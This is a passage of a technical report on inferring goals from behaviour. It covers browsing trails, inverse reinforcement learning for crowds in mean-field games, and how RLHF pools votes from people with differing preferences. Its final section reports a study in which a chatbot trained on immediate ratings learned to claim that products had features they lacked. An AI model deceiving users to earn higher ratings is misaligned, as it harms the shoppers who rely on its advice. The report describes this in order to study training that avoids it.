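| 2 | Exercises | Exercises |
| 3 | Past exam papers | Past exam papers |
| 4 | Job adverts | Research groups |

The worst-case distinctiveness is 3, so the first three pages fit both goals. The condition behind the three-page result also fails here. Spaeh and Tsourakakis write in their paper on continuous time that learning from three observations requires a "model difference in every state", but the two students behave identically on the first two pages.

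Even complete records might not show what the students wanted at the start, because Ben-Porath's ambiguity applies at step 4. If half of all students go on to job adverts and half to research groups, there may be two types of student who had different goals from the first day, or one type who picks a direction at random after the exams. Repeated choices by the same student would distinguish these cases, but most students make this choice only once.

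Lee and colleagues' measure of how easily an analyst can distinguish two chains makes the same problem visible in long trails:

$$D_\pi=\sum_s \pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s),\,p'(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

In this formula, $\pi(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$, and the KL term measures how much the two chains' next-step probabilities differ in that state. The term is zero wherever the chains behave alike. Even a thousand clicks on course notes and exercises would therefore not help identify which of these two goals a student has, but a single click after the exam papers could.

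### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A program that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A program that understands the goal but is slightly mistaken about how the plan works, and so gets two days wrong, will be correct only 98% of the time. Training a program to predict actions would then favour the wrong account of what the person wants.

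Short records make this worse. If an observer sees three consecutive days chosen at random from the hundred, the chance that they include day 100 is 1 in 98. Nearly all the records in a large collection would show only somebody doing a boring task.

Using the log score reduces the problem. This score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a program gave to the actions that actually occurred, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the program with the wrong account gives the boring task a 99% chance every day. Its total is $99\ln0.99+\ln0.01=-5.6$, and most of that comes from day 100. A program with the right account of the goal scores better as long as it gives the correct action a probability above about 94.6% each day. This leaves some room for uncertainty about the details, but a program that gave each correct action a 90% chance would score worse.

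Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and concentrating on getting those right. In their example, that means predicting day 100 correctly. But choosing those predictions requires some idea of what the person might be aiming for.

They also consider the objection that, in real life, the way someone does a boring task may show what it is for. A student preparing for an exam might concentrate on the topics likely to come up, which would be odd for someone studying purely for pleasure. A program that inferred the goal could then make better predictions on all 99 days.

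How far this helps depends on the length of the record. Suppose a student preparing for an exam opens past papers on 20% of days, and one who studies for pleasure does so on 10%. For a typical student preparing for an exam, three days of records would raise the odds that an exam is the reason by a factor of only 1.14, while 99 days would raise them by a factor of about 80. Small differences in behaviour can therefore reveal a person's purpose over months of records, but they help little over three days. This calculation assumes the analyst already knows how often each kind of student opens past papers.

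Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable but doubt that better understanding always leads to better predictions. They give a counterexample from language. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, yet for years programs that used such trees were worse at predicting the next word than n-gram models, which use only the preceding few words. An n-gram model is a Markov chain whose state is those few words. Neural networks have since replaced n-gram models and predict text far better, generally without built-in grammatical trees. They may learn some of that structure on their own, as a network trained on browsing trails might learn something about goals, but a good prediction score would not show whether it had.

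## Inferring goals from the movement of whole crowds

The models of browsing trails treat each user as acting alone, but people often react to what others do. A driver avoids a road because it is full, and a student may apply to a less popular course because most applicants to the popular one are rejected. To infer these people's goals, an analyst has to separate what they want from how they respond to the crowd.

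The usual model for inferring goals from crowd movement is the mean-field game, which two groups of mathematicians developed independently in the mid-2000s. Each agent has a state $s$, such as the road a driver is on, and chooses an action $a$. The mean field $\mu$ is the share of agents in each state. An agent's reward $r(s,a,\mu)$ depends on its own state and action and on the mean field, but not on what any particular other agent does. In a crowd of a million, one agent has almost no effect on $\mu$, so each agent can take it as given. The model therefore replaces about half a trillion pairwise interactions with a single interaction between one agent and the crowd.

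An equilibrium has to meet two conditions. Given how the crowd will move, no agent can do better by changing its policy. And if everyone follows that policy, the crowd does move that way:

$$\mu_{t+1}(s')=\sum_s \mu_t(s)\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,\mu_t).$$

### A crowd treated as one decision-maker

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, inferred a reward by treating the whole population as one decision-maker. Its state is the distribution $\mu$, its action is the policy that everybody follows, and its reward is the population's average:

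$$\bar r(\mu,\pi)=\sum_s \mu(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a,\mu).$$

With only one agent left, ordinary IRL methods apply.

They tried this on hourly records of 406 Twitter users moving between 15 topics, taken from 9 a.m. to midnight for 27 days. The reward they inferred was highest when people were concentrated in popular topics and moving towards them. On six days held back for testing, the model's error in predicting how users were distributed across topics was 58% smaller than that of a standard statistical forecast at the end of the day, and 40% smaller averaged over the whole day.

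This is a good forecast of the crowd, but it reveals little about what any user wanted. The topics changed daily, so Yang and colleagues renumbered them by popularity each morning. Someone who always follows football would appear to switch topics whenever football's rank changed. The policy they fitted also depended only on differences in popularity, so it could capture little of any other motive. They acknowledge that more empirical work is needed to link the inferred reward to anything the population is really optimising.

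### Why the shortcut needs cooperation

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, showed that treating a crowd as one decision-maker is right only if its members cooperate. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The single decision-maker sets everyone's policy at once, so it takes into account how the mean field will change. Its best choice is the social optimum, the policy with the highest average reward when everybody follows it.
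2. A self-interested agent chooses only its own policy and takes the mean field as given. It ignores the costs it imposes on others, so an equilibrium can have a lower average reward than the social optimum.
3. A learner who mistakes an equilibrium for a social optimum will look for a reward under which it would be one. In general, that is not the reward the agents are pursuing.

Yang and colleagues' proposed proof that the two problems are equivalent treats the future value of being in each topic as fixed while the decision-maker chooses today's moves. This assumption is reasonable for one user, whose move hardly affects anyone else, but not for a planner who moves the whole crowd.

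### Two roads

Suppose drivers can choose between two roads. Road A takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers use it, and road B always takes one hour. Road A is never slower, so self-interested drivers all take it, and each spends an hour. If a planner divided them between the roads, the average time would be

$$x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot 1,$$

which is lowest at $x=\tfrac12$, where it equals 0.75 hours. But the drivers on road B would then want to switch, so this split is not an equilibrium.

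Now suppose a learner knows the roads but not how much drivers mind congestion. The learner models the cost of taking road A as $\theta x$ and the cost of road B as 1, and the true value of $\theta$ is 1. A crowd that minimised its average cost, $\theta x^2+1-x$, would all take road A only if $\theta$ were at most ½. A learner who sees everyone take road A and assumes that the crowd minimises its average cost must therefore conclude that drivers mind congestion at most half as much as they really do, and possibly not at all. The learner would also conclude that rerouting could not help, although the best split would cut the average time by a quarter.

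Chen and colleagues say that a unique equilibrium is also the social optimum. The two roads are a counterexample, because everyone taking road A is the only equilibrium but not the social optimum. The shortcut can therefore fail more often than they suggest.

The bias is easier to measure if road B takes 0.8 hours. Then 80% of drivers take road A, both roads take equally long, and each assumption gives a single answer:

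| What the learner assumes | Condition at the observed split | Inferred $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each driver minimises their own cost | $\theta x=0.8$ | 1 |
| The crowd minimises its average cost | $2\theta x=0.8$ | 0.5 |

The extra factor of two comes from the delay that each additional driver causes the others on road A. A cooperative crowd would count that delay, but a self-interested driver ignores it.

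Both answers predict the same traffic if only road B's travel time changes, so accurate forecasts would not expose the error. But if the city widened road A so that it took $x^2$ hours, 89% of drivers would use it, while the learner who assumed cooperation would predict 73%.

### Inferring the individual's reward

Chen and colleagues' own method looks for a reward that makes the observed behaviour best for one agent while the rest of the crowd carries on as before. Write $J(\mu,\pi)$ for an agent's total expected reward, and let $E$ mark what the analyst observed. The population-level method chooses the reward that maximises

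$$J(\mu^E,\pi^E)-\max_{\mu,\pi}J(\mu,\pi),$$

where $\mu$ has to be the crowd movement that $\pi$ produces. The individual-level method maximises

$$J(\mu^E,\pi^E)-\max_{\pi}J(\mu^E,\pi).$$

Each expression reaches its maximum of zero when no alternative does better than the observed behaviour. The expressions differ only in that the second keeps the crowd at $\mu^E$. In practice, the program estimates $\mu^E$ by counting how many agents are in each state at each step. It then computes the best response to that crowd under a candidate reward, and adjusts the reward until the observed agents do as well as the best response.

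Chen and colleagues compared the two methods in five simulated games with 100 agents and 50 time steps, where they had set the true reward. After each method had learned from ten plays of each game, the researchers changed how actions affected the agents' states. They then worked out the best joint policy under the true reward and under each inferred reward. The table shows the average KL divergence between the true-reward policy and each inferred-reward policy over ten runs, where zero means the policies are identical.

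| Simulation | Agents | Individual-level error | Population-level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in product quality | Self-interested | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Malware spread | Self-interested | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Self-interested | 7.09 | 7.55 |
| Virus infection | Cooperative | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| Choosing left or right | Cooperative | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The individual-level method did much better than the population-level one on investment and malware, though the population-level results for malware varied a lot between runs. In rock-paper-scissors, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. An inaccurate estimate of what agents want can still lead to nearly the right behaviour. In the investment game, the best policy under the true reward scored −35.1, compared with −35.5 for the individual-level method and −35.9 for the population-level one.

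The researchers also simulated battles between two teams of 64 fighters on a grid. The individual-level method was more accurate when fighters earned their own rewards, and it needed less data whether rewards were individual or shared. Each play of a game gives the individual-level method a trace from every agent, but the population-level method gets only one record of the crowd.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited traces, the true reward is among the method's solutions. They note that there may be other solutions, and a reward of zero everywhere is always a solution.

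### Whose reward the method recovers

The individual-level method assumes that all agents share one reward, so it can use every agent's trace to estimate an individual's reward. The two-road example shows what happens when this assumption fails. In one crowd, every driver has $\theta=1$, while in another, 80% of drivers have $\theta=0.5$ and 20% have $\theta=2$.

| Crowd | Share on road A when B takes 0.8 hours | Share on road A when B takes 0.7 hours |
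|---|---|---|
| All drivers alike | 80% | 70% |
| Two types | 80% | 80% |

With road B at 0.8 hours, the method infers $\theta=1$ for both crowds. In the mixed crowd, this describes a composite agent that matches nobody, and it isn't even the average, which is 0.8. (Composites can also arise without any interaction, as when a developer pools people's votes on chatbot answers.)

Following the same drivers for a week might not show whether they are identical or a mix of two types. Identical drivers would be indifferent between the roads, so each might keep to one out of habit. Making road B faster distinguishes the two crowds, even if the analyst sees only the totals for each road. Identical drivers move to road B until the times are equal again, while nobody in the mixed crowd has a reason to switch. An analyst who knows about the two types can then infer each driver's type from the road they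 take.

### Maximum-entropy methods

Most later work has kept the shared reward and relaxed other assumptions. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) allows agents to make mistakes by adding a bonus for randomness, or entropy, to each agent's reward. If the bonus is large enough, there is only one equilibrium, so an inferred reward gives a definite prediction.

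Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, study crowds whose overall distribution has stopped changing. Their method chooses the most random policy that reproduces certain long-run averages of the observed behaviour. They prove that this policy and the observed crowd form an equilibrium. The method also allows nonlinear rewards. In a simulated traffic game where drivers' preferences reversed depending on the state, a nonlinear reward reduced the error in the recovered policy more than tenfold compared with a linear one.

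They motivate the work with the example of drivers who weigh time, tolls, fuel and risk differently, but their model gives everyone the same reward function. It can represent a preference that changes with a driver's situation, but not two drivers who want different things in the same situation.

Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extend this approach to agents who maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. They prove that their algorithms converge, and the recovered policies closely matched the true ones in simulations of malware and consumer choice. This version needs no discount factor, but it assumes that agents value a reward in the distant future as much as one today. Alkır and colleagues aim to recover the policy because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Their agents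 also all share one reward.

### Partly selfish crowds

Real crowds may fall somewhere between fully selfish and fully cooperative. *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi, 2026) estimates where a crowd lies in that range. In the model, each agent's cost depends on the crowd's average state. A selfish agent takes that average as given, while a fully altruistic agent acts as if its own choice changed the average. A parameter represents the degrees of altruism in between.

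They prove that an observer who knows the equilibrium policy can recover both the agents' altruism and their cost of effort. The observer must also know how actions change an agent's state and what the other costs are, and the costs must have a particular quadratic form. The researchers think these assumptions are probably why the answer is unique. In a simulation with 100 agents, the method accurately recovered the true altruism level of 0.1. But those agents followed the equilibrium policy exactly, which real people would not do.

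The two-road example shows why such assumptions matter. If road B takes 0.8 hours and drivers give weight $w$ to the delays they cause others, the share $x$ on road A satisfies $\theta x(1+w)=0.8$. An 80% share on road A then fits selfish drivers with $\theta=1$, fully altruistic drivers with $\theta=0.5$, and every combination in between. Traffic data from after road A was widened would distinguish these cases, provided all drivers were alike.

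### When only the crowd is visible

Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs*, consider an observer who sees only how the crowd's average position and spread change over time. They prove that different costs can produce exactly the same movement from every starting point. For example, doubling all the costs leaves the movement unchanged.

The policy is easier to recover. An observer who knows how actions affect movement, and who sees the crowd set off from enough sufficiently different starting points, can work out how it would behave from any other. In 100 simulated games, the method reproduced the crowd's movement with a median error below 1%, but the error in the cost of effort was relatively large. Lambrecht and Laurière conclude that the right aim is to find costs that reproduce the behaviour, even if they are not the true ones. Such costs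 are enough to predict how the crowd will move, but not to learn what its members want.

### Crowds with hidden types

In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that all agents share one reward. They assume instead that each trace comes from one of several hidden types, and train one network to infer the type from the trace and another to learn a reward for each type. In three simulations with 50-step traces, their method came much closer to the true behaviour than methods that assumed a single reward.

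However, each type plays a separate game in this model. A taxi driver of one type responds only to other drivers of that type, even though drivers of both types compete for the same passengers. The model therefore describes several separate, uniform crowds and would not capture how the two types of driver affect each other on road A.

The researchers also applied the method to a month of taxi records from part of Queens, New York, assuming two types of driver. In one setting, when they applied the resulting pricing and driving policy to recorded demand, drivers' average profit rose by 2.8%, or 13 cents a ride, and the number of passengers served fell by 0.4%. Nobody asked the drivers what they preferred, so the higher profit does not confirm that there were two types or that the method inferred their goals correctly.

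*Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games* (2025) covers several populations, each with its own cost function. Researchers do not yet know whether an observer can recover those functions under more general conditions.

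## Pooled votes on chatbot answers

Chatbot developers also learn from the pooled choices of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show each person two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the chatbot to give the kind of answer people choose. Like IRL, RLHF infers a reward function from choices, but the choices are judgements of finished answers.

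Most developers connect votes to rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This is the softmax rule with two options. A reward difference of 1 gives the better answer 73% of the votes, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. A program finds the rewards that make the recorded votes most probable. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to earn high rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular variant, adjusts the chatbot from the votes in one step but relies on the same model of voting.

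Individual voting records are very short. LM Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by its users' votes, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 data, an average of 2.7 votes per person (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). Developers who train a single reward model also ignore who cast each vote, so they treat two votes by the same person as votes by different people.

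### Ranking answers by average win rate

If everyone shared one reward function, pooling the votes would recover it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when people differ. They proved that the pooled model ranks answers by their Borda count, after a voting rule that gives a candidate points for each rival ranked below it. Here the Borda count of answer $a$ is its average chance of beating an alternative:

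$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}p(a,b),$$

where $n$ is the number of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The result follows from how the program fits the rewards. At the best fit, the win rates that the model predicts for each answer add up to the ones it actually had:

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)=\sum_b p(a,b).$$

The left side rises with the fitted reward $\hat r(a)$, so an answer that wins more often on average must receive a higher reward. This assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up for a vote.

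A win rate records how many people prefer an answer, but is a poor guide to how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This makes its answers slightly more useful to the majority, but poorer students miss information that could decide whether they can afford college. Voters who understood how votes were pooled would also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

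### How the least valued answer can win

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium-length ones.

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long | Medium minus long | Chance of choosing medium over long |
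|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, likes long | 0 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 4.7% |
| B, likes short | 4 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73.1% |
| C, likes medium | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73.1% |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 50.3% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, yet they win a narrow majority against long ones:

$$\frac{\sigma(-3)+\sigma(1)+\sigma(1)}{3}=\frac{0.047+0.731+0.731}{3}=0.503.$$

They beat short summaries by the same margin, so they have the highest Borda count. This happens because the curve $\sigma$ flattens. A difference of 1 moves a person's vote 23 points away from an even split, but a difference of 3 moves it only 45 points, so two mild preferences outweigh one that is three times as strong.

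A developer would find nothing wrong with the fit, because rewards of 0 for short, 0.013 for medium and 0 for long reproduce all three win rates exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* examines when a single score per answer can capture a set of comparisons. Such scores capture the comparisons here, but they describe a composite agent that hardly cares about length, even though two thirds of the users care a great deal.

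The result can also depend on which answers the developer offers. Shirali and colleagues give another example with two types of user, in which $y_2$ has a higher average reward than $y_1$. Raising the share of a third answer among the alternatives from 2% to 4% makes the pooled model prefer $y_1$, however many votes it has. This is why *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts the set of candidate answers as part of "ballot design".

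To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions and calculated the results of simulated votes. Changing how often each option appeared altered the ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. But the effect on a trained model may be modest. When they trained reward models on votes from three simulated types of voter with different preferences about answer length, the ordinary pooled model still agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs.

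### What anonymous single votes leave open

A second population, in which everybody has the composite's rewards of 0, 0.013 and 0, would produce the same votes on every pair as types A, B and C together. Medium is the best summary for this population but the worst on average for the other one, and an analyst with one anonymous vote per person can't tell which population is voting. More generally, Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about who voted, no method can learn the ranking by average reward if there are at least two types of user. They also show that standard estimation methods cannot recover how much people's reward differences vary. Knowing that variation would at least warn a developer that the average was unreliable.

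Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give an even simpler case. Suppose half of the users have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. If one half values $y_1$ over $y_2$ by $d$, the overall vote is

$$\tfrac12\sigma(d)+\tfrac12\sigma(-d)=\tfrac12.$$

Every pair of answers splits evenly, whether the two camps feel strongly, feel mildly or don't care at all.

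How much a chatbot's users can lose from this ambiguity is the subject of Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They describe RLHF as fitting the reward function of a "mythical" user. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward that the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and a number $\beta$ sets how reliably people vote for the answer they value more, with $P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(\beta(r(y_1)-r(y_2)))$. If each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

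$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as voters become more reliable, because a voter who always picks the answer they prefer doesn't show how much they prefer it. When people waver between answers of similar value, the size of the majority partly shows how much they care.

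RLHF does worse than this minimum. Its distortion is at least about $\beta$, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the developer limits how far the chatbot may move from its earlier behaviour. If the developer also chooses the two answers in each pair in a correlated way, the distortion may be unbounded. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It searches for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. These figures are for the worst-case population, so a real chatbot's distortion may be much lower.

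Knowing which groups voters belong to helps if members of a group have similar tastes. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let a chatbot use each person's membership of known groups, which may overlap, while still collecting only one vote per person. The distortion guarantee for a group approaches 1 if its members share a favourite answer. In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees and simulated votes, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. When membership is unrelated to people's tastes, the guarantee is no better than without groups. CADENCE depended on context in the same way when it predicted individual paths.

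### Three answers on the ballot

Chidambaram and colleagues argue that developers could learn much more by asking people to pick the best of three answers. Under the softmax rule, the two populations in the summary example then vote very differently:

| Population | Choose short | Choose medium | Choose long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types A, B and C | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| Everyone the same | 33% | 34% | 33% |

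Medium beats each rival one-on-one because types A and B rank it second. When all three are offered, those users mostly vote for their favourites.

Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved the general result in economics in 2012. They showed that one choice per person from three or more options identifies the whole distribution of tastes, given unlimited people. The result requires that the softmax rule correctly describes how people choose, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as its length and accuracy, with each person having their own weights. The features must also vary enough, the answers people see must be unrelated to their tastes, and extreme tastes must not be too common.

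A three-way vote can therefore reveal the distribution of tastes, one of the four targets listed at the beginning of the report, but it reveals less about any one person. In the summary example, a user who picks the long summary from the three has an 80% chance of being type A, but an 18% chance of being type C and having no strong preference.

A simulated test shows how far the theory is from practice. Chidambaram and colleagues invented three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user vote once on which phrase they preferred. They trained several models and picked the best one for each personality. The models picked for the two opposites predicted the preferred phrase 52% and 55% of the time when trained on votes between two phrases, and 58% for both when trained on votes among three. With correct personality labels and plenty of data, the figures were 76% and 77%.

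Many varied two-way votes from the same person could also identify that person's weights. But Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of votes needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a very large number of them. Personal reward models therefore also use other people's votes.

### Repeated votes and the average

A developer who knows each voter's type can recover the ranking by average reward with a simple method. Shirali and colleagues collect one vote from every type on each pair and keep only the unanimous results. In the summary example, all three types choose medium over long with probability $0.047\times0.731^2=2.5\%$, and all three choose long with probability $0.953\times0.269^2=6.9\%$. Long therefore wins 73% of the unanimous results, which matches its higher average reward. The ratio of the two probabilities is exactly $e^{-1}$, where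 −1 is the sum of the three types' differences in reward (medium minus long). However, the method discards 91% of the votes in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of training a chatbot directly on such votes must discard the disagreements to find the right answer.

Aiyer and Shao showed in October 2026 how many votes are enough when nobody knows the types. They consider a site that ranks chatbots and can ask the same user to compare the same two chatbots on the same task $d$ times. If $p$ is the chance that this user votes for the first chatbot, the difference in reward (leaving out the scale $\beta$) is

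$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Since $p^k$ is the chance that $k$ votes all go to the first chatbot, $d$ votes are enough to estimate the first $d$ terms without bias. To do this, the analyst scores each user as $H_W-H_{d-W}$ and averages the scores over users. Here $W$ is the number of the user's $d$ votes that go to the first chatbot, $H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$, and $H_0=0$. With three votes, a 3–0 win scores 1.83 and a 2–1 win scores 0.5, so a consistent preference gets more weight than it would in a simple count.

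Applied to medium and long summaries, the formula gives these averages:

| Votes per user | Expected estimate of medium minus long |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.006 |
| 2 | +0.010 |
| 3 | −0.004 |
| 10 | −0.157 |
| Unlimited | −0.333 |

The estimate has the wrong sign when each user casts one or two votes, and the right sign when each casts three or more. But with three votes each, the estimate is so close to zero that the analyst would need about half a million users to be confident of its sign. With ten votes each, about 500 users would be enough.

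The omitted terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows. If $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average reward between any two chatbots, on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ repeated votes are therefore enough to rank them all correctly. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. A more obvious method, which estimates each user's reward difference within its permitted range and averages the results, needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ votes. Aiyer and Shao also describe a randomised method that collects many votes from a few users and only a few from most, so that the average number per user stays constant however small $\Delta$ is.

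All of this assumes that a user's repeated votes are independent. Someone who remembers choosing the first chatbot may choose it again to be consistent, which would look like a stronger preference. Showing new answers from the same two chatbots each time might reduce this problem, but LM Arena's 2.7 votes per person would still be too few for most purposes.

Even when the method works, it recovers an average preference rather than any individual's. A user who prefers medium to long by 1 has a 2% chance of voting for long three times in a row, and a score of −1.83 would then be badly wrong for that user. Such errors don't harm the ranking because they cancel out across the population. Even the correct average of −0.33 matches no one's preference, since the actual differences are −3, +1 and +1.

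### What a split vote means

So far, everyone has had a preference and the difficulty has been that people's preferences differ. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, drop this assumption. They let each person prefer the first answer, prefer the second or have no preference, and suppose that people without a preference toss a coin when the website forces them to choose. An even split then fits three very different populations:

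| Population | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | If people may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | Nobody does |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | Nobody does |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | Everybody does |

If people waver between answers, a developer could reasonably average out the variation in their votes. If they split into two camps, the developer should offer each camp a different answer. If nobody has a preference, the developer should ask a better question.

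Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by $\tau$, the variance between people in their average vote, counting a vote for the first answer as +1 and one for the second as −1. They write $\alpha$ for the share of responses that express no preference, and $\mu$ for the average vote. Anonymous forced votes identify $\mu$ and otherwise imply only that

$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

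If 70% vote for the first answer, $\mu$ is 0.4. Between 0% and 60% of the responses could then be coin tosses, and $\tau$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

Asking some people twice identifies $\tau$, because the rate of disagreement between two people is exactly $\tau/2$ higher than the rate between one person's two answers. Letting people abstain identifies $\alpha$. Neither change can replace the other, as the table shows. A developer can make both changes on a small sample and leave the rest of the votes as they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their formulas only on data simulated from the same model. People who dislike admitting that they have no opinion may also not abstain when they should.

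### Answers with no opinion behind them

Political scientists have long known about that last problem. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many Americans who were asked the same survey questions at different times gave nearly unrelated answers on several issues. He concluded that they had no stable opinion and called their answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the votes and ratings used to train chatbots often record non-attitudes too.

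Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated almost the same material more than once. In the PRISM data set, 20% of such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Among PluriHarms pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

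People may also give unstable ratings when they do have an opinion but put it together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Psychologists call these opinions constructed preferences. One person gave 87, and later 54, to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second, and a developer could learn something about that person's values from both reactions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 large differences in ratings of identical material, and attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to constructed preferences. These shares apply only to ratings that had already proved inconsistent, and the researchers relied on their own judgement of whether people could have opinions about a topic.

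Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the inconsistency was not random. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. So it is risky to assume that noise cancels out in a large sample. But the more consistent raters may not be the better ones. Someone who rates nearly every request 100 will be very consistent, whether or not they have thought about it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

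Consistent votes also don't show that people are judging the same thing. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may apply their own meaning consistently for years. Their repeated votes would suggest different preferences, when they may only have read the question differently.

### Judgements before and after the consequences

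Even a firm, well-understood preference between two answers is a judgement made on the spot. The quality of a chatbot's advice depends on what happens after someone follows it, and people usually vote before they find out. Their vote is then partly a forecast, which the chatbot's answer can influence.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how the timing of judgements affects a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, but the shopper had to ask. They trained one version on judgements made right after the conversation, and another on judgements made after the judge had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the shopper's requirement. A language model played both shopper and judge during training. As training on immediate judgements went on, satisfaction rose while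 the shoppers' results got worse, because that version had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

In a later test of similarly trained chatbots, 200 participants each received a requirement, talked to one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The results score is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

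| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Results score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. More participants would not have helped, because the first chatbot's immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well its users did.

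According to Liang and colleagues, simulated outcomes help even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. Training therefore doesn't reward the chatbot for raising false hopes. But training with a simulator that is wrong about outcomes would still lead the chatbot to give bad advice.

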